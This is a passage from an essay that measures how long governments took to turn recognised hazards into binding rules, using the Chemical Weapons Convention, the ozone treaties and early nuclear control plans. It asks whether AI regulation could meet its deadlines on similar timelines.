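# How long governments take to turn a recognized hazard into binding rules, and whether AI leaves that much time

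## What counts as recognition, what counts as binding, and the stages between

Governments usually regulate a dangerous technology some time after people notice the danger, and the delay before a binding law has ranged from months to most of a century. This delay now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers expect advanced AI systems to create risks of global catastrophe, and a rule adopted after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. Every AI rule therefore has a deadline, the last date at which it could still reduce the risk it addresses. Would binding rules on AI meet their deadlines if they took as long as earlier rules did?

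Judging whether AI leaves enough time for binding rules requires measuring how long earlier rules took, which is harder than it sounds. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, states give up chemical weapons and destroy the ones they have. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, puts the negotiations at 12 years. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, Walker (2022), who spent 35 years in the British foreign ministry's arms control research unit, counts some twenty years of talks. SIPRI (1997), the Stockholm peace research institute, looked back almost 100 years when the treaty took effect. All three are right, but the periods they cover start and end at different points.

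### Six dates

A fair comparison between hazards needs the same dates for each of them:

- Warning: the first published, specific claim by qualified people that the hazard exists.
- Official recognition: the first statement by a government, or by several jointly, that the hazard is real and needs action.
- Formal proposal: the first written draft of a binding rule, or mandate to negotiate one, from a government or international body.
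- Signature, for a treaty, or enactment, for a national law.
- Entry into force: the date from which the treaty or law legally binds.
- Operative control: the date from which the rule changes conduct, through permits, inspections, bans or penalties.

A lag is the time between two of these dates, and a figure for a lag means very little until one knows which two.

A binding rule is a law or treaty that imposes duties. Declarations, guidelines and voluntary promises can matter a great deal, but they don't count as binding. For example, in 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 for a definition of chemical weapons that included tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces had been using in Indochina. The resolution created no legal duties, and the United States voted against it. A later presidential order still let American forces use both in certain situations, according to *The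 Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990), a guide from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

Conduct can also change without a rule. Britain had destroyed its chemical weapons by 1956, four decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. This does not count as operative control, because no treaty required it.

### How a rule becomes binding

A treaty begins with a mandate, in which governments choose a forum and agree on what their negotiators may discuss. The chemical weapons talks took place in the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so a single delegation can delay the talks. Negotiators there kept a "rolling text", a draft updated at the end of every session. Disputed wording could go in brackets, and footnotes recorded objections. Once the parties have settled the disputes, they adopt the text, but it does not yet bind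 anyone. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, defines adoption as the act that establishes the treaty's form and content.

Signature comes next. Most large treaties are signed subject to ratification, meaning that each state must later confirm its consent, often with a vote in its legislature. Until then, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature does not establish consent to be bound. It does oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, a much weaker duty than the duty to carry the treaty out.

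Ratification can take decades. The United States proposed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war, but did not ratify it until 1975. A dispute between the executive branch and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee over whether the ban should cover tear gas and herbicides caused the last few years of delay.

Ratifications then have to add up. Most multilateral treaties set a threshold, and the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention appears in the US State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force*: 180 days after the 65th ratification, and in no case less than two years after the treaty opened for signature. Even with perfect enthusiasm, then, the convention could not have bound anyone before January 1995. (States can sometimes agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* has an entry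 for the practice.)

A statute follows a shorter path inside one country. A legislator or minister introduces a bill, which is enacted once the legislature passes it and, in many systems, a head of state signs it. The law may take effect at once or later. Very often, though, it contains only general duties and leaves an agency to decide which firms they cover, at what thresholds and with what paperwork. The agency drafts regulations, takes comments, publishes a final version and gives firms time to comply, and inspectors have little to enforce until that time is up.

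The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997, but its controls did not take effect at American chemical plants until three years later. Congress passed the statute applying it to private industry in October 1998, the Commerce Department issued regulations at the end of 1999, and international inspections of American industrial sites began in May 2000.

### Whose alarm starts the clock

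Recognition is harder to define than binding. Risk salience means how prominent a hazard is in people's minds, and it depends heavily on which people one considers.

Specialists, newspaper readers and negotiators became alarmed about chemical weapons in different decades. Specialists remained aware of them after the Second World War. In the mid-1950s they discovered a new family of nerve agents, the V-agents, and the major powers built up large arsenals. UNIDIR argues that the public mostly missed this because its attention had moved to nuclear weapons. The American use of herbicides and tear gas in Indochina brought the subject back, and in 1968 the Geneva committee put it on its provisional agenda. In 1988, photographs of a chemical attack on civilians in northern Iraq appeared widely in the media. NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history from India's authority for the Chemical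 Weapons Convention, describes revulsion abroad and growing momentum in the talks. Yet the chairman of the negotiations, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), dated "a real sense of urgency" only to 1991.

For AI, Oliver Guest of the think tank Rethink Priorities has proposed marking the start with a "risk awareness moment". *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023) defines this as a point after which the relevant audiences are so concerned about extreme AI risks that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". Extreme risks are those at least as bad as a global catastrophe, and the measures could include national regulation or agreements between countries or laboratories. The relevant audience depends on the measure. A safety agreement between AI companies might require only their leaders to be worried, while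 national regulation requires concern among people in government and perhaps voters.

Guest's term refers to a state of concern, whatever caused it and however quickly it built up. A "warning shot" is the usual name for a single alarming event, such as an AI system causing serious damage. Such an event may frighten nobody important, and people may become frightened without one, for example because they read a book or because opinion gradually shifts among their colleagues.

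In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht criticises people in AI policy who make politically hopeless proposals and assume that some future shock will make them possible. A shock can just as easily produce a bad policy. Leicht's example is France, which recognised the German threat but responded with an outdated defence, a fortified line that German forces bypassed through the Ardennes in 1940.

Guest gives several reasons why even sincere, widespread concern isn't enough. The necessary measures may be too hard to put in place quickly. Officials who come to appreciate AI's power may also see its benefits and decide the risk is worth taking. Rival countries may each want a deal but fail to reach one because neither trusts the other to keep it.

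Guest makes a point in a footnote that probably deserves more prominence. Governments are most likely to be convinced by AI systems that look very powerful, or by one that has already caused a disaster. By the time such systems exist, systems capable of something much worse may not be far behind. If that is correct, governments will recognize the hazard late and have little time left to make binding rules. Some audiences may never be convinced at all, if AI progresses faster than the public can react.

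The concept is weaker as a tool for studying history, because a risk awareness moment is much easier to spot when a treaty soon followed than when nothing did. Anyone who identifies past moments by looking for when political action began will find short lags, largely because of the method, and will tend to miss cases in which governments worried but never made a rule.

### One treaty, many lags

Chemical weapons have no single clear warning date. States condemned poison in war long before industry could produce it in bulk, and NACWC traces this back to a Franco-German agreement against poison bullets in 1675. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. That promise can count as official recognition, and it came before the first large-scale use of gas, by Germany near Ypres in Belgium on 22 April 1915 (AP 2015). Ypres is the natural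 place to start counting, although the attack was the hazard itself rather than a warning of it.

A binding rule then followed fairly quickly, when states adopted the Geneva Protocol in June 1925, ten years after Ypres. Someone interested only in the use of gas could stop counting there. But the protocol left countries free to develop, make and store the weapons, and about 40 reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The measured delay therefore depends at least as much on the choice of rule as on the choice of dates.

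A ban on possession took far longer. In March 1933, Britain submitted a draft that would have barred states from developing chemical weapons at any time. Strictly by the definition, this was the formal proposal, but the conference considering it broke up in January 1936 and never met again. In the talks that eventually succeeded, the Soviet-led group of states submitted a draft covering both chemical and biological weapons in 1969 and one covering only chemical weapons in 1972.

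Even the start of negotiations is open to argument. The Committee on Disarmament's *Decision adopted at the 69th plenary meeting held on 17 March 1980* (1980) set up a working group, but only to define the issues for negotiation. UNODA's figure of 12 years fits that date. The Conference on Disarmament's *Decision on the re-establishment of an ad hoc subsidiary body* (1984) authorised "the full and complete process of negotiations", though it still excluded the final drafting. Counted from the 1984 decision, the diplomats took eight and a half years to agree on a text.

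The end dates are more certain. The convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The United States destroyed the last weapon in member states' declared stockpiles on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW (2023), which runs the treaty, confirmed this the same day. The lags, in years, are as follows.

| Start | To signature (1993) | To entry into force (1997) | To last declared weapon destroyed (2023) |
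|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, July 1899 | 93.5 | 97.8 | 123.9 |
| Gas attack near Ypres, April 1915 | 77.7 | 82.0 | 108.2 |
| Signature of the biological weapons treaty, April 1972 (Walker's start) | 20.8 | 25.1 | 51.2 |
| Working group, March 1980 | 12.8 | 17.1 | 43.3 |
| Full negotiating mandate, February 1984 | 8.9 | 13.2 | 39.4 |
| "Sense of urgency" among negotiators, 1991 | about 2 | about 6 | about 32 |

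So the same treaty took about two years or about 124, depending on which stages are counted. The two-year figure, in the bottom row, starts from the nearest thing here to a risk awareness moment among decision-makers. It offers only limited encouragement for AI, because those two years rested on decades of earlier work. By 1991 the negotiators had a long draft, the Soviet Union had already accepted intrusive inspections, and the Cold War was ending.

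An easy mistake with figures like these is to count from the first warning for one hazard and from the first negotiation for another. The biological weapons treaty took three years from Britain's 1969 draft to signature in 1972, while the chemical weapons treaty took 78 years from the gas attack at Ypres in 1915 to signature in 1993. On those figures, chemical weapons seem to have taken 26 times as long. Counting both from 1969, when governments tabled drafts on each, lowers the ratio to about eight. That difference still needs explaining, but most of the original gap came from using different starting points.

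It is also a mistake to treat a signed treaty as a binding one. In Paris, 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention within two days, but Hungary became the 65th state to ratify it only in late 1996. By mid-April 1997, SIPRI counted 162 signatures and 74 ratifications. Russia, one of the two main possessors of chemical weapons, had still not ratified when the treaty took effect. In May, the Acronym Institute (1997) reported that the new organisation's first director-general called persuading Moscow to ratify his "top priority". Russia ratified in November.

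A preparatory commission spent those four years hiring and training inspectors, writing procedures and setting up a laboratory. This is partly why inspectors could visit an American destruction plant at Tooele, Utah, in June 1997, only weeks after the convention entered into force. By the definition above, operative control began with that visit. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and other mass-casualty threats, the convention gave its original members ten years to destroy their stockpiles. That deadline fell in April 2007, and the United States finished destroying its stockpile 16 years late.

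For AI, the date of operative control is the one to compare with the deadline. If states signed a treaty a month before the deadline but inspectors could not start work for another four years, the treaty would very likely come too late.

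## Ozone: from the 1974 warning to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. People often cite its rescue to argue that governments can deal with a global hazard in time. The warning is fairly easy to date because it came in a single scientific paper.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy ozone. Industry liked CFCs because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and barely react with anything at ground level. That stability also lets them last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine survives each reaction with ozone, so one atom can destroy over 100,000 ozone molecules,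 according to an American government figure in IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025), a short history from a think tank that reports on environmental negotiations.

### From the warning to a ban on spray cans

US officials recognized the hazard within about a year. According to *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997), a House committee held hearings in December 1974, and two White House committees set up a task force in January 1975. Six months later, the task force reported that CFC releases were "a legitimate cause for concern" and recommended that agencies start writing regulations if the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, confirmed its assessment.

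Nobody was sure which US agencies could regulate sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In June 1975 the Justice Department concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate pesticide sprays, the Food and Drug Administration could regulate sprays for food, drugs and cosmetics, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate other household sprays. No agency had authority over sprays for industry or cars. Congress filled part of that gap in October 1976 with the Toxic Substances Control Act, which regulators used to ban nonessential CFC sprays in December 1978. The ban took effect four and a half years after the 1974 warning, but it covered only one group of products.

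Canada and a few Nordic countries also phased out CFC propellants. The European Community settled for a voluntary limit on production in 1979, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*.

CFCs in spray cans were relatively easy to restrict. Other propellants already existed, and consumers had started boycotts after Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in products like deodorant and hair spray. Cosmetic and household sprays made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, but Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) note in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* that growth in other uses offset the reductions from the bans.

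A second American law, the Clean Air Act amendments of August 1977, mattered more. It required the EPA to regulate any substance that the agency could reasonably expect to endanger public health or welfare by affecting the ozone layer. Congress had been considering nearly the same wording since 1975, but the first bills failed because of provisions unrelated to ozone.

### A treaty without limits, then one with them

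International action took much longer. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) took up the subject in 1975, and governments then adopted a nonbinding World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer, which coordinated research and monitoring. (UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40* dates the plan to 1976, but most accounts, including the official UN history, *Protecting the ozone layer* by Andersen and Sarma (2002), date it to 1977.) In 1981 UNEP formed a group to draft a convention, which counts as the formal proposal, and in March 1985 twenty states signed the Vienna Convention.

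The Vienna Convention obliges its parties to take "appropriate measures" against activities that damage the ozone layer and to cooperate on research, but it does not limit any chemical. It is a binding treaty, so one could use it as the end point for measuring the delay. The Montreal Protocol is a better end point because the convention did not require any CFC producer to change anything.

Two months after the Vienna signing, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a 40% drop in ozone over Antarctica the previous October. In models at the time, the loss so far was a few percent. The survey had recently considered ending the measurements at its Halley station to save money, since nothing seemed to be changing.

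In September 1987, about two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrialized countries agreed to freeze their production and consumption of the five most common CFCs, then halve both by 2000. They also agreed to a freeze on halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet each obligation. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, and its first binding limit, the Article 2 freeze on CFC consumption, took effect that July.

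| Event | Date | Years since the warning | Years since the ozone hole paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (Molina and Rowland) | June 1974 | 0 | |
| Official recognition (US task force) | mid-1975 | 1 | |
| US ban on nonessential sprays | December 1978 | 4.5 | |
| Formal proposal (UNEP drafting group) | 1981 | about 7 | |
| Signature of the Vienna Convention | March 1985 | 10.7 | |
| Ozone hole paper | May 1985 | 10.9 | 0 |
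| Signature of the Montreal Protocol | September 1987 | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| Entry into force of the protocol | January 1989 | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Operative control (CFC freeze) | July 1989 | 15.0 | 4.1 |
| End of CFC production, industrialized countries | 1996 | 21.5 | 10.6 |
| End of CFC production, developing countries | 2010 | 35.5 | 24.6 |

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13.2 years after the 1974 warning and 2.3 years after the ozone hole was reported. Which interval is the fairer measure depends on what moved them to act.

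### The usual story

Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that the record does not support any step of the conventional account very well. In that account, scientists became certain, the public demanded action, governments negotiated a treaty, and companies then invented substitutes for CFCs.

The evidence that public alarm led to the Montreal Protocol is weak. The official UN history, cited by Dialogue Earth, found very few press stories on ozone depletion in the United States, China, Britain and the Soviet Union between 1977 and 1985. The New York Times ran about 20 in 1982, more than ten leading newspapers together printed in any other year of that period. In a poll of Americans in December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and fewer than half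 of respondents expressed "serious concern" about it. The United States had signed the protocol a few months before the poll and ratified it a few months after.

This evidence has gaps. The press count stops in 1985, just as the ozone hole became news, so it leaves out coverage during the Montreal negotiations. The article doesn't name the pollster, and a problem ranked fourteenth can still worry a lot of voters. But if public alarm had forced the treaty through, a poll taken three months after the signing would probably have shown more of it.

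Public concern was higher after the 1987 treaty. In polls collected in *Comparing perceptions of risk*, 56% of Britons in May 1989 said they were very worried about the ozone layer, and 60% of Americans in March 1990 called the problem very serious. Gallup (2000) dates the peak of American environmental concern to 1989, the year of the Exxon Valdez oil spill. That is too late to explain the treaty, though public concern may have helped governments tighten it in 1990. Public pressure explains the spray-can bans much better, since the boycotts came before them.

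The science wasn't certain either. Estimates of future ozone loss varied widely from year to year, and in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences report suggested that the threat was somewhat smaller than scientists had thought. The report helped the case of some members of Congress who were already trying to remove the EPA's duty to regulate from the Clean Air Act. Senator Robert Stafford led the effort that stopped them. According to UNEP's *Science panel event*, even the Vienna Convention was based on information "supporting a hypothesis". In December 1987, three months after Montreal, the EPA wrote in its proposed rule for carrying out the protocol that it had "de facto assumed that the ozone hole is not related to CFCs and halons".

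By 1985 the World Meteorological Organization had published a three-volume assessment reflecting growing agreement that the threat to the ozone layer was real. Governments had good evidence that the risk existed, though its size was still poorly established.

### A lawsuit and a hole

Pielke and Betsill attribute the American return to the talks to the 1977 law. In October 1980, under President Carter, the EPA acknowledged that CFCs were dangerous and proposed an immediate freeze on production. Ronald Reagan won the election a month later, and his EPA did not act on the proposal. But the law still required regulation if CFCs were dangerous, and the agency had already acknowledged that they were.

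In May 1983 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, threatened to sue the EPA. EPA officials began trying to withdraw the 1980 notice, but a court could have reviewed the withdrawal and demanded scientific evidence that CFCs were safe. Several EPA scientists refused to argue that they were. The council sued in November 1984. Early in 1985 the agency's new head, Lee Thomas, agreed to consider a settlement, and a deal that December committed the EPA to more research, a series of workshops and support for the Vienna Convention.

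The suit, Thomas's change of course and the Vienna Convention all came before the Antarctic paper, so the ozone hole doesn't seem to have started the move toward regulation. It can't have prompted the Vienna Convention, although a UN handbook (2018) says that discoveries about ozone, including the Antarctic one, "catalyzed" both that treaty and the Montreal Protocol.

The ozone hole may well have spurred governments to reach agreement in Montreal. IISD writes that it did, and Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* takes the same view in its title. The best evidence is in a footnote to Pielke and Betsill's own paper. Peter Usher of UNEP told them that the years before Vienna lacked the intensity and urgency of the years before Montreal. The pace of negotiations fits his recollection. Governments took about four years to draft the Vienna Convention, which contained no limits,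 and then a little over two to agree in Montreal to halve CFCs.

*Lessons from the Stratospheric Ozone Layer Protection for Climate*, from IGSD, an environmental policy institute in Washington, credits ozone protection partly to the "good fortune" of a hole that only manufactured chemicals could explain. That is true in hindsight, but the EPA's December 1987 statement suggests that regulators were not yet relying on it. The hole may well have alarmed diplomats before anyone had settled its cause.

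Most likely, the lawsuit brought the United States back, and the hole then made governments move faster and accept deeper cuts. We can only guess how much faster, because we don't know what would have happened in 1987 without the hole. The 2.3 years built on a decade of research programmes, national bans and drafting sessions, much as the final two years of the chemical weapons talks built on earlier work, so the 13-year figure is the safer one to use.

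### DuPont and the substitutes

Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, the American company with about a quarter of the world CFC market, identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. This seems at first to support another popular account, that the Montreal Protocol was easy because replacements for CFCs were ready.

Chemicals that might replace CFCs still had to be developed into products, though. In 1979 DuPont reported that alternatives were possible in principle, but that all had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would take ten years of research. When the threat of broad regulation faded around 1980, DuPont and the other producers stopped their research within a year. In mid-1986 the EPA asked DuPont for an update, and the company gave essentially the same answer as in 1979, having done no further work.

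DuPont's position changed in two steps. In August 1986 the association of American CFC producers and users responded to the scientific evidence of risk by cautiously endorsing mild international controls, roughly a freeze. It complained loudly when American negotiators went on to push for eliminating CFCs. In March 1988, six months after the protocol was signed, another major scientific assessment appeared and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

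Most of the practical breakthroughs also came after governments signed the protocol. In January 1988 Bell Laboratories and AT&T announced a cleaning fluid, made from orchard and forest products, that could replace half of one CFC's uses within a year. In May the American food packaging industry agreed to drop CFC-12 within a year. In December 1989 German manufacturers announced that they could halve the CFC-12 in insulating foam. HFC-134a went into commercial production only after the treaty. The Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to switch, describes the protocol as the signal that led industry to invest.

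Dialogue Earth's title overstates the case. The prospect of substitutes made the treaty easier to accept, and DuPont's managers saw a market in them, but the company had shelved its research when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when regulation looked likely. The political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Dialogue Earth also quotes, seems closer to the truth in calling it a "chicken-and-egg situation".

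### Starting before everyone agreed

The Vienna Convention was useful despite its seemingly weak terms because it gave governments something to sign while they still disagreed about CFCs. Britain and France, for example, were more cautious about restricting them than the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries. The treaty was a framework convention, in which states first agree that a problem deserves attention and set up meetings, research and data sharing, then put the costly duties in a separate protocol later. Most signatories were in no hurry to ratify the convention, but the arrangement was loose enough that states signed the Montreal Protocol before the convention had entered into force.

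The protocol was also designed to be revised. Panels of scientists and engineers report to the parties, who can then tighten the rules. To control a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which each state must ratify. To speed up the schedule for a chemical already on the list, they need only an adjustment, which binds every party without further ratification, one of the slowest stages in treaty-making.

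The parties used both routes quickly. In London in 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs and halons by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the dates forward again, and industrialized countries ended CFC production in 1996. The parties at Copenhagen also added controls on the fumigant methyl bromide and agreed to phase out HCFCs by 2030. HCFCs were industry's first replacements for CFCs and are less damaging to ozone. In 2016 another amendment covered HFCs, which don't deplete ozone but do warm the climate.

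Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could no longer trade CFCs and halons with those that had joined. Poorer countries that joined got extra time to comply and money from the Multilateral Fund, which has supported over $4.2 billion in projects since 1991. According to the UN, the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol became the first treaties in UN history to be ratified by every state in September 2009.

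It is hard to say how long this success took, because the rule that states signed after 13 years was fairly weak, and they agreed to eliminate CFCs only in 1990, 16 years after the warning. Using only the date of signature makes the process look both slower and more complete than it was.

### What the delay cost

Willi and colleagues estimated what the world would have gained by acting at once. They assume that governments start replacing CFCs in 1975, at the pace the protocol later achieved, using options they judge were feasible at the time. CFC use falls by 97% in sprays and by half in insulating foam, and better servicing of equipment cuts production by a further quarter. From 1980, an existing chemical, HCFC-22, replaces CFC-12 in a fifth of its use as a refrigerant. Developing countries, which account for less than 5% of consumption, switch at the same time as everyone else.

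The model first splits each year's CFC production by use, because some uses release the gas faster than others. A spray can releases its gas within a year, while insulating foam may hold it for decades. The model uses this split to estimate yearly emissions, then calculates concentrations from those emissions and how long each gas survives in the air (about 52 years on average for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12). Finally, it converts the concentrations into an index of the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone, which scientists use as a proxy for the damage.

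| | Middle latitudes | Polar regions |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the index compared with what happened | about 20% lower | about 30% lower |
| Recovery compared with current expectations | about 20 years sooner | about 25 years sooner |

Each year of the 12-year delay from 1975 to 1987 added roughly two years to the ozone layer's recovery. IISD reports that the layer over Antarctica is now expected to recover around 2066. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and early action would have avoided the equivalent of 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000, about 16% of the world's actual carbon dioxide emissions in those years.

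However, early action would not have prevented the ozone hole. The index over the poles would still have peaked at about its 1985 level, and the hole had formed by then. Willi and colleagues conclude that the 1974 warning came too late to avoid it. That is slightly stronger than their scenario supports, because the scenario assumes the action they thought feasible, which leaves most refrigerant use in place, rather than a total ban.

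The scenario's assumption about sprays is feasible, because North America had nearly eliminated CFCs from them by 1978. Its assumptions about foam and solvents are less certain. Several of the techniques behind them date from 1988 and 1989, when companies were working under a signed treaty, but the scenario moves the savings back to 1975. It also leaves out any early cuts in halons and other ozone-destroying chemicals, which would have made the benefits larger.

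An earlier study, *A pro-active stratospheric ozone protection scenario*, seems more hopeful. It models a phase-out that starts ten years before Montreal and lets countries permanently keep using a fair amount of ozone-depleting chemicals. In this scenario, stratospheric chlorine stays below its level when scientists discovered the ozone hole, at what the study calls a moderate extra cost. The study concludes that governments can regulate global atmospheric problems before nasty surprises occur.

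The two results differ less than they appear to. In both scenarios, chlorine ends up near or below its level in 1985, when the hole was discovered, but Willi and colleagues point out that a discernible hole had already formed at a lower chlorine level. Staying below the 1985 level would have made the hole smaller but might not have prevented it.

Willi and colleagues write that they "are not arguing that the path taken was unreasonable" for governments in the 1970s. Many scientists still doubted the theory, nobody had produced a credible analysis of costs and benefits, and projections showed no noticeable loss of ozone until the middle of the 21st century. A government that trusted those projections could reasonably think it had decades, but it had about ten years before scientists found the ozone hole, in a place where nobody had been looking for one.

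The protocol came too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole, which was already unavoidable, or very nearly so, when Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974. Its controls took effect 15 years after that warning, soon enough to prevent the severe global depletion that models project would have happened by the middle of this century without the protocol. The EPA has estimated that full compliance will spare Americans more than 280 million cases of skin cancer.

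## Nuclear weapons: from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Scientists warned about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one, whereas companies had been selling CFCs for over forty years when chemists warned about them. The nuclear warning reached the leaders of the United States and Britain, which were developing the bomb together. Even so, the main treaty on nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), did not open for signature until 24 years later.

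### Warnings before the first bomb

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the American and British bomb project had progressed. He discussed how to control the bomb with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces much of the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt, dated 3 July 1944. In the memorandum, Bohr argued that without timely agreement on controlling the new materials, a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any advantage from the bomb.

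Bohr thought the Allies should approach the Soviet Union while the war was still on and the bomb unfinished, because a later offer, with rival programmes already well advanced, could look like coercion. In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea of an international agreement, agreed to keep the bomb secret and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Atomic Archive reproduces their short note as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube alloys" was the British code name for the project.

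That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, wrote a memorandum for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. They thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. To prevent an arms race, they proposed that countries share all their scientific information through an international organization with access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

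General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. One reason for his confidence was a secret American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, and because it was secret, few people could challenge his estimate. After the war, Stimson gave a range of four to twenty years in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* and argued that the exact figure mattered much less than having the Soviets as willing partners by then.

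July 1944 seems the fairest date to use for the warning. Bohr's memorandum of that month doesn't strictly count as one, since nobody published it at the time, but it reached people who could have acted on it. The United States, Britain and Canada officially recognized the hazard on 15 November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, when they declared that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb and called for international control. The Soviet Union joined the effort in December. In January 1946, less than six months after the bombing, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to make proposals.

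### An authority that would own the uranium

The State Department needed a plan to bring to the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official, gave the job to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the main scientist among them. In under eight weeks they wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They began by trying to design an inspection system but concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not work.

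Their reasoning was partly technical. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so if countries could make the fuel, only their promise would keep them from making the explosive. Inspectors would have to know as much about each process as its operators did, including any process the operators had invented to cheat. A single uranium enrichment plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check on people as well as instruments. Barnard and colleagues doubted that enough good scientists would want such dreary work. They also thought that constant official suspicion would make countries want to cheat.

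They therefore proposed to take the dangerous activities away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that made bomb-usable material. Countries could still operate research reactors and power stations under licence. Anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose, which would make inspection much easier. The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would inherit all of them if the agreement collapsed.

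The Baruch Plan relied on the assumption that uranium was scarce, which seemed reasonable in 1946. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, notes that by the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium and controlling the mines was no longer practical. If governments had set up the authority the plan proposed, they would probably have had to redesign it within about ten years.

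The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages, ending with how to build the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the information the Americans would need to reveal just to discuss the plan could cut up to a year from a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme. The committee deliberately set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, so he changed it. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), keeps the authority but adds punishments, and it removes the five great powers' veto in the UN Security Council in cases where a country had broken the atomic rules. Baruch argued for speed because a country that seized one of the authority's plants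 might have a bomb within twelve months, too soon for long debates about what to do.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty. The *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946), which the UN's catalogue lists at three pages, would have banned the bomb first and left most of the details of control for later.

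| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns dangerous plants | The authority, along with all mines | The authority owns or manages them; private firms keep mining and refining | Countries |
| Inspection | The authority licenses and inspects whatever it doesn't own | The same, with an early survey of uranium and thorium | A committee works out methods later |
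| Penalties | No automatic ones | Swift punishment, set out in the treaty | Each country passes its own law |
| Security Council veto | Not addressed | Removed for violations | Kept |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Disposed of once the control system works | Destroyed within three months |

### Who would go first

The hardest point to settle was the order in which the two sides would act. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to let outsiders survey its uranium at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have collected the information and then walked away without losing much. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint in July 1946. He compared the talks to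 a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and their scientific progress, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan instead put the risk on the Americans, who would have destroyed their bombs before anyone had a working way to check that the Soviets weren't building some.

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which several critics thought irrelevant. Wallace and Acheson pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, other countries could respond however they liked, including by war, and a Security Council vote would hardly matter. By then Baruch had told the American public so often that the issue was essential that giving way would have been awkward.

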